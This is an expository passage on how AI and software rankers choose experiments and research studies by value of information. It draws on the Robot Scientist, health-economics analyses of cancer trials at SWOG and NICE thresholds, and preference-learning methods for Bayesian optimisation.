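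Simulation can help a principal choose the budget. In *Optimal Learning for Sequential Decisions in Laboratory Experimentation*, Reyes and Powell (2020) suggest simulating a planned series of experiments 1,000 times and counting how often it fails to reach the target. The principal can then see how much a larger budget would reduce the risk of failure. Reyes and Powell acknowledge that the simulation's inputs are rough estimates.

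Other limits concern harm. Some are hard, like a ban on animal tests, and others are probabilistic and rule out an experiment only if the chance of some harm is too high. The health officials and doctors in the earlier examples put probabilistic limits on the action that follows an experiment, but a laboratory can also put them on the experiment itself.

Suppose the durability test carries a 2 per cent chance of a serious fire and the firm allows at most 1 per cent. At L = 20 the firm must run the toxicity test instead and loses 0.6 million in net value. Paying 0.6 million to avoid a 2 per cent chance of a fire is reasonable only if the fire would do at least 30 million of harm. The limit is too strict if the fire would only destroy a 5 million laboratory, but if it could kill several people, the harm may be far greater than 30 million and the firm might want a stricter limit.

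A limit on the probability of harm takes no account of how bad the harm would be, except to the extent that its author considered this when setting it. Limiting the risk of each experiment also does not limit the total risk. If fifty independent experiments each have a 1 per cent chance of causing a fire, the chance of at least one fire is about 40 per cent. A small difference in estimated risk can also have a large effect, because a 1 per cent limit excludes a test estimated at 1.1 per cent but applies no penalty to one estimated at 0.9 per cent. If the AI supplies the estimates, it effectively decides whether some experiments near the limit are allowed.

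Banning some experiments outright is less tidy than subtracting a numerical penalty for every harm. The best argument for bans is that a penalty protects people only as well as the ranker estimates the experiment's value. If the ranker overestimates that value tenfold, it can easily exceed a correctly set penalty, but a ban would still exclude the experiment. Ethics committees and regulators also tend to write rules rather than assign numbers to harms. Somebody still has to judge whether a particular experiment breaks a rule, and Bengio and colleagues would have the AI itself screen out dangerous or unethical experiments.

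Language models seem able to stay within a simple limit once it is stated. In *Designing Informative Actions*, Arxidin, Zeng and colleagues (2026) asked two families of models to design experiments that would show why a machine-learning system had improved. Each prompt gave a budget of 4, 6 or 8 units and a cost rule: 1 unit for setup, 0.6 for each component removed, and 0.35 for each repetition. They scored each design by its information gain per unit of cost and gave zero to any design over budget. For example, removing six components with nine repetitions costs 7.75 units and keeps its full score under a budget of 8, but a tenth repetition raises the cost to 8.1 units, so the design scores zero. When the prompt asked for a complete design, 715 of 720 responses were valid and within budget.

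In the same experiments, when the prompt asked the AI only to name an action, a fixed program filled in the components and repetitions, and the resulting designs averaged 13 per cent of the best affordable information per unit of cost. When the AI specified the complete design, the average was 76 per cent for one family of models and 57 per cent for the other. The size of the gap depends on the program that filled in the details, which was rather crude. But any laboratory that follows a vague recommendation also has to fill in the details, and its choices affect both the cost and the value of the experiment.

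### The Robot Scientist and its price list

*Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist* (King, Whelan and colleagues, 2004) describes the best-known physical test of a ranker with human-stated costs. The system, the first Robot Scientist, which King now calls Adam, worked out what yeast genes do. It took yeast strains that each lacked one gene, added nutrients, and measured whether the yeast grew. If a strain grew only with a particular nutrient, the missing gene was probably needed to make that nutrient. The software formed hypotheses about which enzyme each gene encodes, chose the next experiment, and discarded hypotheses that the result contradicted.

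The selection rule came from Bryant, Muggleton and colleagues, in *Combining Inductive Logic Programming, Active Learning and Robotics*. Its aim is to eliminate all hypotheses but one at the lowest expected cost. Finding the cheapest sequence of experiments is intractable in general, so the rule uses an approximation:

$$EC(H,T)\approx\min_{t\in T}\big[C_t+p(t)\,\bar C\,J(H_t^{+})+(1-p(t))\,\bar C\,J(H_t^{-})\big]$$

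Here $H$ is the set of remaining hypotheses, $T$ the set of available trials, $C_t$ the price of trial $t$, and $p(t)$ the probability of a positive result. $H_t^{+}$ and $H_t^{-}$ are the sets of hypotheses that would be left after a positive result and after a negative result, respectively. $J$ is the estimated number of further trials needed to choose among the hypotheses left, and $\bar C$ is the average price of the other trials. The rule therefore adds the price of a trial to the likely cost of the trials that would still be needed after it.

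Suppose four hypotheses are equally likely and other trials cost 50 on average. A trial that costs 10 and splits the hypotheses two against two leaves one more trial to run, for a total of 10 + 50 = 60. A trial that costs 5 and separates one hypothesis from the other three has a 0.75 chance of leaving three, for which $J$ is 2, so its expected total is 5 + 0.75 × 50 × 2 = 80, and the first trial is the better choice despite its higher price.

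The formula includes costs but no benefit to subtract them from. The researchers had already decided that they wanted the right answer for every gene, so the software only had to find it cheaply. This suits a principal committed to settling a question, but the formula gives no reason to stop if the answer costs more than it is worth. Bryant and colleagues left that decision to people, who could limit spending and the number of trials.

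The nine nutrients on the price list had relative costs ranging from 10 for anthranilate to 9,375 for phosphoenol pyruvate, according to Aberystwyth University's *Proof of Principle Experiments*. Testing eight strains with one or two nutrients at a time gave 360 possible experiments, which would have taken more than 180 days to run. The team allowed five rounds. Biologists already knew what the genes did, so the team could measure how often the robot was right.

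King and colleagues compared the robot's rule with random choice and with always choosing the cheapest experiment not yet done (cheapest-first). Experiments chosen by the robot's rule cost a third as much as those chosen by cheapest-first and a hundredth as much as those chosen at random. The news site Hayadan reported final accuracies of 79.5 per cent for the robot's rule, 73.9 per cent for cheapest-first and 57.4 per cent for random choice. The robot needed half as many experiments as cheapest-first to reach 70 per cent accuracy.

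Much of the hundredfold saving over random choice probably comes from avoiding phosphoenol pyruvate, which anybody with the price list could do. It costs almost fifteen times as much as the next most expensive nutrient. Nine of the 45 possible combinations of one or two nutrients include it, so five random choices have about a 69 per cent chance of including it at least once. The threefold saving over cheapest-first is a better measure of the rule, because cheapest-first also avoids expensive chemicals.

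The team also gave the task to nine graduate computer scientists and biologists. *Refining Metabolic Network Models in the Robot Scientist Project* (Craven, 2009) quotes the finding that the robot and the best human did not differ significantly in the number of rounds they needed to reach a given accuracy. The group was small, and needing a similar number of rounds does not show that they would spend a similar amount of money. Still, physical comparisons are rare. *A review of active learning approaches to experimental design* (Sverchkov and Craven, 2017) explains that running real experiments just to test a selection method is usually impractical, so most researchers rely on simulations or old data.

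People supplied the goal, the prices, the limits and the biological model, and the software computed a good ranking from them. This approach worked partly because the problem was narrow. *The Robot Scientist Project* (King, Young and colleagues, 2005) makes clear that cost meant the price of chemicals. Technicians still moved trays in and out of the incubators by hand, and the formula left out their time. Each experiment needed roughly the same handling, so this omission hardly affected a choice between two single experiments. It could have affected a choice between one expensive experiment and several cheap ones, which together need more handling.

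The definition of cost has changed little since. *Boolean matrix logic programming for active learning of gene functions*, a more recent paper from the same line of research, also counts only reagents. In simulation, its system recovered deleted gene functions for about a tenth of what random selection cost.

King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, argues that money is not enough. A realistic measure, on this view, should also include:

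- the time an experiment takes, and what else the equipment could be doing
- the scarcity of samples and reagents
- the probability that the experiment fails
- risks to safety and the environment
- whether experiments can run in parallel
- the value of confirming an important result quickly
- the expected scientific importance of the knowledge.

Laboratory records could supply several of these without any value judgment. One is the probability of failure, which can matter more than the price. If the durability test has a 30 per cent chance of producing no usable result, its value at L = 20 falls from 4.6 to 3.2 and its net value from 1.6 to 0.2, so it ranks below the toxicity test. Assessing safety requires both a forecast of harm and a judgment of how bad that harm would be. Speed and scientific importance are benefits, so a ranker whose utility already includes them would count them twice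 if it also treated them as reductions in cost.

### Costs that nobody stated

A ranker that adds up stated costs counts an unstated one as zero. Costs omitted at random across experiments would only make the ranking less precise, but a search for high scores tends to favor experiments that use resources with no stated cost. Suppose an AI finds a version of the toxicity test that costs 0.6 million instead of 1.0 million because the firm's own chemists prepare the samples, which takes time worth 0.9 million to the firm. If nobody has stated a cost for that time, the new version scores 0.4 million higher than the original but leaves the firm 0.5 million worse off. The more versions the AI searches, the more likely it is to find one like this.

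The same applies to side effects, except that the harm may fall on someone outside the firm. A ranking that counts only what the firm pays leaves out toxic waste, suffering in laboratory animals and danger to neighbours. If nobody decided to give these harms zero weight, a score that does so is a constructed goal in the sense used earlier, even though it looks value-free.

In some laboratories the omitted costs are much larger than the stated ones. *Beyond the Desk* (2026) reports interviews with scientists about using AI in physical experiments. One who operates on rats feared that one piece of wrong advice could waste ten hours of surgery and the months spent training the animal. A ranker given only the price of anaesthetic would rate the operation as cheap and would have little basis for recommending something safer first.

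Reyes and Powell describe a case in which people corrected for a ranking that left out how hard each experiment was to prepare. Researchers wanted to find out which parts of an RNA molecule are accessible, using probes that attach to a short stretch of it and glow. Making and testing each probe is expensive. The ranker scored every probe by its value of information, and one group scored far above the rest. Some probes in this group were easier to make because the laboratory already had the materials, but the calculation did not include this. The scientists could see all the scores, so they could weigh them against the effort of making each probe.

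As with the days for counting infections, several options were nearly as good as the best one, so choosing a convenient probe lost little. Returning only the top choice would have hidden this. Reyes and Powell give another reason to show all the scores. Some models assign the highest value to extreme temperatures or concentrations, where experiments are hard to run and the model is least reliable. A scientist may know about both problems without having entered either into the ranker.

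But the RNA case does not prove that people must always make the final choice, because the missing fact was what was in a store cupboard, and a ranker connected to the laboratory's stock records could have used it. King says that an AI scientist's plans must take account of which reagents are available, which equipment is busy and which samples will keep. Better records can fill this kind of gap, but they cannot determine how much an animal's suffering should count.

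A checklist like King's reminds people of categories of cost, but someone still has to put a figure on each, and no list is complete. The workers abroad who will dismantle the old batteries would not appear under "equipment" or "reagents", and perhaps not under "safety" if the firm takes that to mean its own staff. Default prices cover more than a checklist does. A ranker could charge for any unpriced resource at the rate the laboratory last paid, or penalise any experiment with unfamiliar effects. But the penalty has to be high enough to make up for the costs nobody listed, without being so high that the laboratory only runs the kinds of experiment it has always run.

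It may be more practical to ask how large an omitted cost would have to be to change the ranking. At L = 20 the durability test leads the toxicity test by 0.6 million. The ranker can report that it has no price for the three months the durability test would occupy the firm's only climate chamber, and that the toxicity test should go first if those months are worth more than 0.6 million. The laboratory manager can probably judge whether they are without working out an exact figure. This works only for costs that the ranker can identify, not for effects missing from its model of the world.

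Human review can catch some of those, but reviewers have their own biases. Reyes and Powell observe that scientists tend to choose the experiments that are easiest to do. A scientist who passes over the top-ranked experiment may have noticed a real cost that the ranking left out, or may just dislike setting up a new machine. Asking for the reason helps, because a real cost can then be included in the next calculation.

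Review also becomes harder as laboratories speed up. Reyes and Powell warn that with robots, people can no longer rely on a scientist's expertise to make up for the limits of the mathematics. King and colleagues designed the successor to their first robot to start more than 1,000 experiments a day. Checking 1,000 experiments at one minute each would take nearly 17 hours. People in such a laboratory can still review the price list, the limits and a sample of the experiments, but a cost they leave out can affect thousands of choices before anyone looks at one.

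## Rankings built on human-stated values in medical research funding

Health economists have used value of information to compare medical studies since the late 1990s. People state what health is worth, and analysts use a simulation to work out which studies would improve treatment decisions enough to justify their cost. In the cases below, human analysts did the job an AI ranker would do and found that the funders had not told them everything they needed to know.

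### From a treatment decision to a ranked list of studies

*Value of Information Analysis for Research Decisions* (Fenwick, Steuten and colleagues, 2020) describes the standard procedure. A task force of ISPOR, the professional society for health economics and outcomes research, wrote it for people who fund research or decide which treatments a health system will pay for. Analysts first define the decision by specifying which treatments are available, for which patients, whose costs count, which outcomes matter and over what period. They then build a model that predicts each treatment's costs and health effects from quantities such as survival rates and side effects.

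To compare treatments for different diseases, analysts usually measure health in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. One QALY is a year of life in full health. Analysts multiply each year by a quality weight, with 1 for full health and 0 for death, so four years at a weight of 0.5 count as 2 QALYs. The weights usually come from surveys in which members of the public compare states of health. A willingness-to-pay threshold, $\lambda$, then converts health into money. It is the most that the payer will spend to gain one QALY, and it gives each treatment a net benefit:

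$$\text{net benefit}=\lambda\times\text{QALYs}-\text{cost}$$

Analysts next give each uncertain quantity a probability distribution. Fenwick and colleagues warn against leaving out a distribution for lack of data, since that amounts to assuming the quantity's value is known exactly. The computer draws a value for every quantity, which together represent one way the truth might turn out, and calculates each treatment's net benefit. It repeats this perhaps 10,000 times.

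Fenwick and colleagues illustrate the calculation with three treatments and five draws, measuring net benefit in QALYs by converting costs into health. Treatment Y has the highest average net benefit, 13 QALYs, so the payer would choose it today. Choosing the best treatment separately in each draw would give an average of 15, so perfect information is worth 2 QALYs per patient. If 100 patients a year face the decision for five years, the total is 943 QALYs after discounting later years. At $50,000 per QALY, that is worth about $47 million. The analysis stops if research would cost more than this ceiling.

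The five-year figure is a forecast of how long the decision will matter, and it could be wrong if a rival drug appears or a patent expires. With the same discounting, ten years would raise the ceiling to about $88 million, so a $60 million trial that fails the test at five years would pass at ten. Fenwick and colleagues note that published analyses tend to use one year and then 10 to 20 years, without clear justification.

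If the ceiling is higher than the cost of research, the analysts work out which groups of uncertain quantities are worth learning about. They then simulate the results of particular studies, with a given number of patients and length of follow-up, and calculate the expected value of sample information (EVSI) per patient. The final score is the expected net benefit of sampling (ENBS), which is Raiffa and Schlaifer's net gain under another name:

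$$\text{ENBS}=N\times\text{EVSI}-C$$

$N$ is the discounted number of patients whose treatment the result could still improve, so it excludes those treated before the result is available. $C$ is the cost of the study, including the health that participants lose if they receive the worse treatment while it runs. Analysts can use this score to choose the best design for one study and to rank different studies. If no design scores above zero, the existing evidence is good enough for the decision.

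### A public price for health

England has an official range for $\lambda$. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, or NICE (2026), which advises the health service on which treatments to fund, raised it in April 2026 from £20,000–£30,000 to £25,000–£35,000 per QALY. According to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NICE cost-effectiveness thresholds increased as UK strikes trade deal with United States*, this was the first formal increase since NICE began in 1999. The new range applies only to technology appraisals, which NICE uses for medicines and some other health technologies. For ultra-rare diseases, NICE uses £100,000 to £300,000.

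Raising the value placed on a QALY by £5,000 can reverse a ranking of studies. Suppose two new drugs each cost £10,500 more per patient than the treatments they would replace. Drug A adds either 0.35 or 0.5 QALYs and drug B either 0.3 or 0.42, with the two figures equally likely for each drug. At £25,000 per QALY, the middle of the old range, drug B would break even at best, so a trial of it is worth nothing. Drug A would gain £2,000 per patient if the higher figure is right and lose £1,750 if the lower one is. The health service would adopt drug A without a trial, for an expected gain of £125 per patient. A perfect trial would raise the expected gain to £1,000, so it is worth £875 per patient.

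At £30,000, the middle of the new range, drug A breaks even at worst. The health service would adopt it regardless of a trial's results, so the trial is now worth nothing, while a perfect trial of drug B is worth £750 per patient. The order has reversed without any new evidence about either drug. The new range still includes £25,000, so an official range does not always determine which study comes first.

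A ranker can use a threshold like this without inferring anybody's values, because the government has stated it. But the number does not measure what a year of health is worth to people in England. The UK government's *Changes to NICE regulations* describes a new power for ministers to set the standard threshold, and a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Prescription Drugs* (2026) links the increase to a deal with the United States. NICE said that the new thresholds were also meant to support the life sciences sector and the wider economy. These may be good reasons to pay more for drugs, but they are not obviously reasons to prefer one clinical trial to another.

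The standard range reflects only part of the government's values, even for health. NICE can pay more when a treatment may cure a disease or reduce serious inequalities, and up to ten times as much for ultra-rare diseases. A ranker that applied £30,000 to every disease would rank research on ultra-rare ones too low by the government's own standards. NICE also plans to adopt new quality weights for EQ-5D-5L, a standard health questionnaire, after assessing how they would affect QALY estimates. The new weights could move a study up or down the list.

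### Three studies at a US cancer research group

The United States has no equivalent official threshold, so researchers who tried the method there had to choose one. Most of the evidence on how funders respond comes from SWOG, formerly the Southwest Oncology Group, a cancer research network that runs clinical trials funded by the National Cancer Institute.

*Value of Information Analysis within a Stakeholder-Driven Research Prioritization Process* (Carlson, Thariani and colleagues, 2013) reported a pilot with 13 outside advisers to SWOG, including patient advocates, insurers, test developers and oncologists. The advisers had already picked three genomic tests as research priorities: a test of ERCC1, a marker meant to guide chemotherapy in early lung cancer; a test for EGFR mutations, meant to guide drug treatment in advanced lung cancer; and a group of blood markers meant to detect the return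 of breast cancer. The advisers ranked the tests, saw an estimate of what perfect information about each would be worth, and ranked them again.

Each estimate is roughly the number of patients affected over ten years, times the chance of making the wrong decision today, times the average loss from a wrong decision. For the breast cancer markers, these were about 417,000 patients, 43 per cent and $11,700, which gives $2.1 billion. For EGFR, about 170,000 patients, 12 per cent and $1,600 give $33 million. ERCC1 had two estimates, $2.8 billion for stage I cancer and $2.2 billion for stage II.

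ERCC1 stayed first, but the breast cancer markers moved from third to second, ahead of EGFR. Some advisers had regarded the markers as an old technology that doctors used inappropriately. The estimates led them to see this as a reason for further study, since either the health system was wasting money on the markers or many women could benefit. Seven of the 13 advisers said the results had changed their ranking, and all 13 said they would use such an analysis again.

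There was no comparison group, so a second round of discussion might have changed some rankings even without any numbers. The advisers also had no money to allocate. The estimates were only upper limits on the value of a study, not the value of any real one. Seven researchers spent about 40 per cent of their time on the work for seven months, at a cost of around $250,000.

A committee that has to decide within weeks cannot use a method that takes seven months. In *Development and Evaluation of an Approach to Using Value of Information Analyses*, Bennette, Veenstra and colleagues (2016) built a faster one using nine trial proposals that SWOG had reviewed between 2008 and 2013. An earlier version, described in *Prioritizing research* (Bennette, 2015), needed four or five hours of one researcher's time per proposal and could return an estimate within a week. It took most of its numbers from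 the proposal and described patients by at most three states: alive before the trial's main outcome, alive after it, and dead. It worked for eight of the nine proposals but not for the ninth, in which the treatments differed in their effects on quality of life but the trial would have measured only survival.

The researchers then had to decide what counted as a benefit. Bennette, Basu and colleagues (2014), in *Incorporating Stakeholder Preferences into the Development and Presentation of Value of Information*, describe three possible scales: the trial's own main outcome, QALYs, and QALYs converted into money with the costs of care subtracted. SWOG's members disagreed about costs. "You can't say an improvement in survival is a negative because of costs," one told Bennette. Others thought it naive to ignore the price of cancer drugs. The researchers left the disagreement unresolved and reported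 health benefits and costs separately.

They also had to predict when doctors would adopt a new treatment, and assumed they would do so if it was at least 80 per cent likely to be more effective, whatever it cost. This rule is meant to describe how doctors actually decide, not how they ideally would, so information can have negative value. A trial of a new prostate cancer drug would have produced health gains worth $1.0 billion at $100,000 per QALY, but its net value was −$4.2 billion because a good result would have led doctors to prescribe an expensive drug.

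Bennette valued the same trials at $100,000 per QALY in one chapter and $150,000 in another, which shows how much the threshold matters. The four trials that scored highest at $150,000 were:

| Trial | Health benefit at $100,000 per QALY ($bn) | Net value at $100,000 ($bn) | Net value at $150,000 ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| More extensive surgery for bladder cancer | 3.3 | 3.1 | 4.75 |
| Exemestane plus an antibody, breast cancer | 6.6 | −0.7 | 2.60 |
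| Capecitabine plus dasatinib, breast cancer | 4.3 | 0.4 | 2.55 |
| Everolimus, breast cancer | 2.1 | 0.4 | 1.45 |

The exemestane trial rises from joint fourth of eight to second. It has the largest expected health gain but also adds about $7.3 billion to spending on care, so its score depends heavily on the dollar value placed on a QALY. On these figures, it would overtake the surgery trial at about $215,000 per QALY. As with L in the battery case, SWOG would only have to say whether its value was above or below that figure.

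The cost of running the trials hardly affected the order. Bennette assumed $10,000 per patient, or about $7 million for the exemestane trial, which is far less than the billions of dollars in health benefits and drug bills. The number of available patients limited the choice more. A different selection from the same proposals, using no more patients than SWOG's approved trials needed, would have had an expected health benefit of $26.3 billion instead of $11.3 billion. SWOG had rejected the exemestane and capecitabine trials, which had the two highest health benefits. Bennette presents this as a proof of concept and asks what other criteria might explain the rejections.

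The last test was the most realistic. In *Integrating value of research into NCI Clinical Trials Cooperative Group research review*, Carlson, Kim and colleagues (2018) gave estimates to the 12 members of the committee that decides which of SWOG's proposals go to the National Cancer Institute. Between February 2015 and December 2016, the members scored nine new proposals from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), before and after seeing the estimates.

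| Proposal | Estimated net value ($bn) | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer of unknown origin | 16.4 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Bladder | 2.4 | 2.75 | 2.50 |
| Breast, 276 patients | 2.4 | 2.75 | 2.88 |
| Pancreatic | 0.73 | 2.50 | 2.83 |
| Breast, 60 patients | −0.03 | 2.88 | 3.38 |
| Breast, 1,000 patients | −0.07 | 2.50 | 2.56 |
| Gastric | −1.1 | 2.50 | 3.40 |
| Colorectal, 86 patients | −1.1 | 2.22 | 2.50 |
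| Colorectal, 102 patients | −2.1 | 3.00 | 4.00 |

Seven scores got worse, one improved and one stayed the same. The average worsened from 2.79 to 3.12. Scores for the five proposals with negative estimates worsened by 0.55 on average, while scores for the four with positive estimates barely changed. It looks as if the members responded to negative estimates and ignored positive ones, but nine proposals are too few to be sure. Carlson and colleagues found no statistically significant link between the estimates and the changes in score. They did find a significant difference between the rankings before and after (p = 0.03), but their test is sensitive to a general shift in scores, and most of the scores shifted the same way.

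The proposal with by far the highest estimate kept the worst score and ended up tied with the proposal that had the lowest estimate. No recommendation changed from approval to rejection or the reverse.

Investigators complained that drug prices, which they could not control and which might change, lowered the estimated value of their proposals. Carlson and colleagues responded by adding a second estimate that left out treatment costs, in effect treating every drug as free, and on this measure all nine proposals had positive value. Investigators who worked on uncommon cancers objected that multiplying by the number of patients put their trials at a disadvantage. The team therefore added estimates per patient, which moved the 102-patient colorectal trial from last place to sixth.

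The committee also cared about things that no version of the estimate included. In the final survey, members who had also answered the first one rated the importance of the estimates at 5.0 out of 7, compared with 6.0 for a trial's scientific contribution and 5.9 for its clinical importance. Their rating of economic value had risen from 3.8 to 4.8. Of the 12 members who answered the final survey, 42 per cent supported adding the estimates to the review process, 41 per cent were neutral and 17 per cent were opposed. Carlson and colleagues describe a similar outcome in an earlier British pilot, where the committees found the results interesting but did not change their decisions.

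The members were not necessarily wrong to hold back. The votes were anonymous and the researchers had only averages, so nobody can tell why the trial for cancer of unknown origin scored so badly. The members may have doubted that it could recruit 600 patients, or distrusted an estimate of $16.4 billion from a three-state model. The three SWOG studies tested whether people would accept the estimates, but none tested whether following them leads to better research.

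### What the analysts filled in

SWOG's members had trouble stating both their values and their beliefs. Trial proposals contained too little earlier evidence to show how likely a new treatment was to work, and the clinical experts struggled to estimate this. For the older proposals, Bennette used the record of past cancer trials instead. The model assumed a 60 per cent chance that the new treatment was at least slightly better and a 25 per cent chance that it was as good as the trial's designers hoped. Committee chairs accepted these figures as reasonable, but giving every trial the same starting odds removes one of the main reasons for ranking one above another. For the new proposals, Carlson and colleagues surveyed the whole disease committee, partly to prevent a trial's designers from making its prospects look too good.

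Records of past trials can also inform estimates that a committee might otherwise guess. Bennette found that 145 of 787 cancer trials, or 18 per cent, had failed or were on course to fail to recruit half of their intended patients. A statistical model based on features of each trial gave the bladder surgery trial a 72 per cent chance of recruiting at least half of its patients. Accounting for this chance reduced the trial's expected health benefit, valued at $150,000 per QALY, from $4.95 billion to $3.57 billion. Feasibility was among the criteria the committee rated most highly, and at least the recruitment part of it can be included in the calculation without any judgment about what matters.

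In the genomic study, the threshold was a different kind of guess. Carlson and colleagues examined several thresholds but showed the advisers results at $150,000 per QALY, because Americans appeared willing to pay about that much. They had inferred the goal of American society rather than that of SWOG, some of whose members rejected subtracting costs at all. Fenwick and colleagues recommend presenting results for a range of thresholds, which would have shown the advisers whether the ranking depended on the threshold.

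Some of the analysts' seemingly technical choices favour one kind of study over another. The SWOG researchers assumed that every result would stay useful for ten years, counted from before the trial began. A trial that reports after two years then has eight useful years left, twice as many as one that reports after six. With a 15-year period, the two trials would have 13 and 9 useful years left, a ratio of less than 1.5. A short period therefore favours quick trials, even though the same period applies to every trial.

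The choice of whose costs to count can matter just as much. Minelli and Baio (2015), in *Value of Information*, point out that a disease of working age may cost society a great deal in lost production, and that nobody may know how much. Measuring that loss could be the top research priority if the analysis covers the whole of society, but has no value if it covers only the health service. They also note that QALYs, which they consider a convenient common currency, depend on strong assumptions about the consistency of people's preferences.

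A funder could not reasonably approve every assumption in such a model. *Influence of modeling choices on value of information analysis*, which re-examined two of the SWOG proposals, divides the assumptions between the people who decide on trials and the modellers. It assigns the uncertainty about a treatment's effect, the evidence needed to change medical practice and the size of the trial to the people who decide on trials. It leaves the choice of survival curve, the length of each step in the model and the number of simulation runs to modellers. This is a sensible starting point, but any technical choice that changes the ranking should also go to the funder for approval.

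The public threshold replaces only one part of a funder's utility, the rate at which it would exchange money for health. SWOG also wanted to study rare cancers because drug companies often neglect them, and its members valued scientific contributions whose effect on patients nobody could predict. The calculation could include the preference for rare cancers as an extra weight for those patients, if the members could agree on one. Bennette preferred to leave the weight unstated and use the estimates to show how much health would be lost by favoring rare cancers. This requires less of the members than naming a weight, and they can still change their minds after seeing the loss.

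Finding values in the medical literature and checking them with clinicians took most of the four or five hours spent on each proposal. Software that reads trial reports could probably shorten the search and repeat the analysis for many thresholds, time periods and adoption rules. It could also fill in the same default assumptions for hundreds of proposals, with fewer clinicians reviewing each one.

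Some organisations have since given the method a formal role. The Dutch National Health Care Institute was the first health technology agency to require it in its guidelines, according to ISPOR's *Value of Information Analysis*. In 2026, *Update to Trial Forge Guidance 2* added it to the criteria for deciding whether to run another study of how to conduct trials, such as a test of a recruitment method. Under the five existing criteria, researchers were unlikely ever to conclude that they should stop, because there was so little evidence on most trial methods. The method has a more modest role in *Developing the research roadmap together*, from a project on childhood cancer surgery, where patients, parents and surgeons help to propose the research questions and the calculation helps to choose among them.

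## Learning what the human wants from comparisons and questions

Nobody at SWOG gave a number for how much extra a trial in a rare cancer should count, but most members could probably have said which of two finished trials they would rather have paid for. Elicitation means finding out a person's utility by asking questions or offering comparisons like this one. A ranker can use it when the principal cannot write a utility down. It works best if the questions bring out preferences the principal already has.

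### Learning a utility from comparisons

*Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes* (Lin, Astudillo and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for experiments that return several results at once. For example, a firm testing battery recipes learns the capacity, price and running temperature of each one, but may have no formula for trading these off. If $x$ is a recipe, $f(x)$ is its results and $g$ is the firm's utility function, the firm wants the recipe with the highest $g(f(x))$, but the program has neither function at the start.

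The program represents each function with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a best guess and a margin of error for every input, including untested ones. It then alternates between two stages. In the experimentation stage, the laboratory tests a batch of recipes and the program updates its model of $f$. In the preference stage, the program shows the decision-maker two sets of results, such as a cheap battery that runs hot and a more expensive one that stays cool, and the decision-maker picks the better one. The results can be hypothetical, so the next pair appears immediately, without waiting for the laboratory.

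People sometimes pick the option they like less, so the program treats an answer as evidence about $g$ and not as proof. It assumes that the person chooses $y_1$ over $y_2$ with probability

$$\Phi\left(\frac{g(y_1)-g(y_2)}{\sqrt{2}\,\lambda}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\lambda$ measures how error-prone the person is. Two equally good options have an even chance, and a much better option nearly always wins. This assumption does more work than it seems to. Comparisons between certain results reveal only an order, while the value of information is an average of utilities and so depends on how far apart the results are. The program gets the distances from the idea that people make more mistakes when two options are close.

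A question has a value of information too, with the person's answer in place of an experimental result and the option that the program would recommend, $y$, in place of the firm's action:

$$V(y_1,y_2)=E\big[\max_y E(g(y)\mid \text{answer})\big]-\max_y E(g(y))$$

Calculating this directly is slow, because the program has to find the best recommendation after every possible answer to every possible question. Lin and colleagues prove that when people make no errors, the program can find a best question by maximising something much simpler, the expected utility of the best option:

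$$\mathrm{EUBO}(y_1,y_2)=E\big[\max\{g(y_1),g(y_2)\}\big]$$

With errors, the question chosen this way falls short of the best error-free question by at most about 0.43$\lambda$.

Suppose the program assigns result A a value of 6 with certainty. It assigns B a value of 2 or 9 and C a value of −20 or 4, with even odds in each case. Without a question, it recommends A. If it asks the person to compare A with B, it can recommend whichever they prefer, which is worth 7.5 on average, so the question is worth 1.5. Asking them to compare A with C is worth nothing, even though C's value is much more uncertain than B's, because A is worth more than C in both cases.

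The program also tries not to ask about results that no recipe could deliver. Before each question, it draws one plausible version of $f$ from its model and takes both options from that version's outputs.

Lin and colleagues tested the method on simulated problems with three to nine results per design, including vehicle safety and car cab design. Their simulated decision-makers answered 75 comparisons in three rounds and gave the wrong answer 10 per cent of the time. The method found better designs than searches that modelled preferences over designs directly or mapped every possible trade-off, and came second only to a search that knew the true utility. Asking all 75 questions after the first batch of experiments worked about as well as spreading them out, so a scientist might need only one session with the program.

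The researchers gave every simulated decision-maker a fixed utility. The tests therefore show that the program can recover a utility from noisy answers when one exists. At the end, the person sees the results of all the experiments and picks a favourite, so they don't have to accept a bad choice if the program has learned their utility badly. But the best recipe may then never be tested.

### Newer ways of asking

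Later work has changed most parts of the method. *Bayesian Optimization with Preference Exploration using a Monotonic Neural Network Ensemble* (Wang, Branke and Poloczek, 2025) replaces the Gaussian process for $g$ with a group of neural networks in which more of a good result can never lower utility. This improved on the earlier method in the paper's tests, but the assumption can be false for a given principal. For example, a material may need to be neither too stiff nor too flexible, and someone then has to restate stiffness as a distance from the target. Wang and colleagues also show people only results that the laboratory has already observed, since hypothetical ones may lead people to expect what no design can achieve.

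Wu and Gardner (2026), in *Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning*, derived an exact formula for the one-step value of a comparison in searches where people compare designs. This value had been slow to calculate, and researchers had considered an exact formula intractable. Choosing comparisons with the formula often worked better than existing rules, though Wu and Gardner also describe a case in which it does poorly.

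Other researchers use conversation instead of comparisons. In *LILO* (Kobalczyk, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the decision-maker comments in ordinary language, and a language model turns the comments into preference signals. A Gaussian process still guides the choice of experiments. This combination did better than comparisons alone or a language model alone, especially when feedback was scarce. *GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and Gray, 2026) chooses each question in a conversation by what the answer should reveal about the user's preferences. In tests with simulated investors, its portfolio recommendations improved within the first few questions.

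Tests with real experts are less common. In *Preferential Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization for Drug Discovery* (2025), experts ranked candidate drugs that differed in properties such as binding strength and half-life. A model trained on 80 per cent of the resulting comparisons predicted the rest with high accuracy. This is encouraging, but comparisons taken from a single ranking cannot contradict one another, so the test could not show whether the experts would have ranked the drugs differently if asked in a different way.

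### How much of the utility a ranking needs

Finding the best of many designs requires a fairly detailed utility function, but ranking two tests can require much less. At the prices used earlier, the firm only has to say whether L is above 32. The ranker can find this out with one comparison: would the firm rather lose 32 million outright, with nobody harmed, or have toxic batteries on the market, with all the consequences? If it would rather lose the money, the toxicity test goes first, however far above 32 L is.

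Someone has to supply the other inputs before the ranker can work out which question to ask. If the chance of toxicity were 0.05 instead of 0.1, the dividing line would be 72, and a firm that had already said "above 32" would have to answer again.

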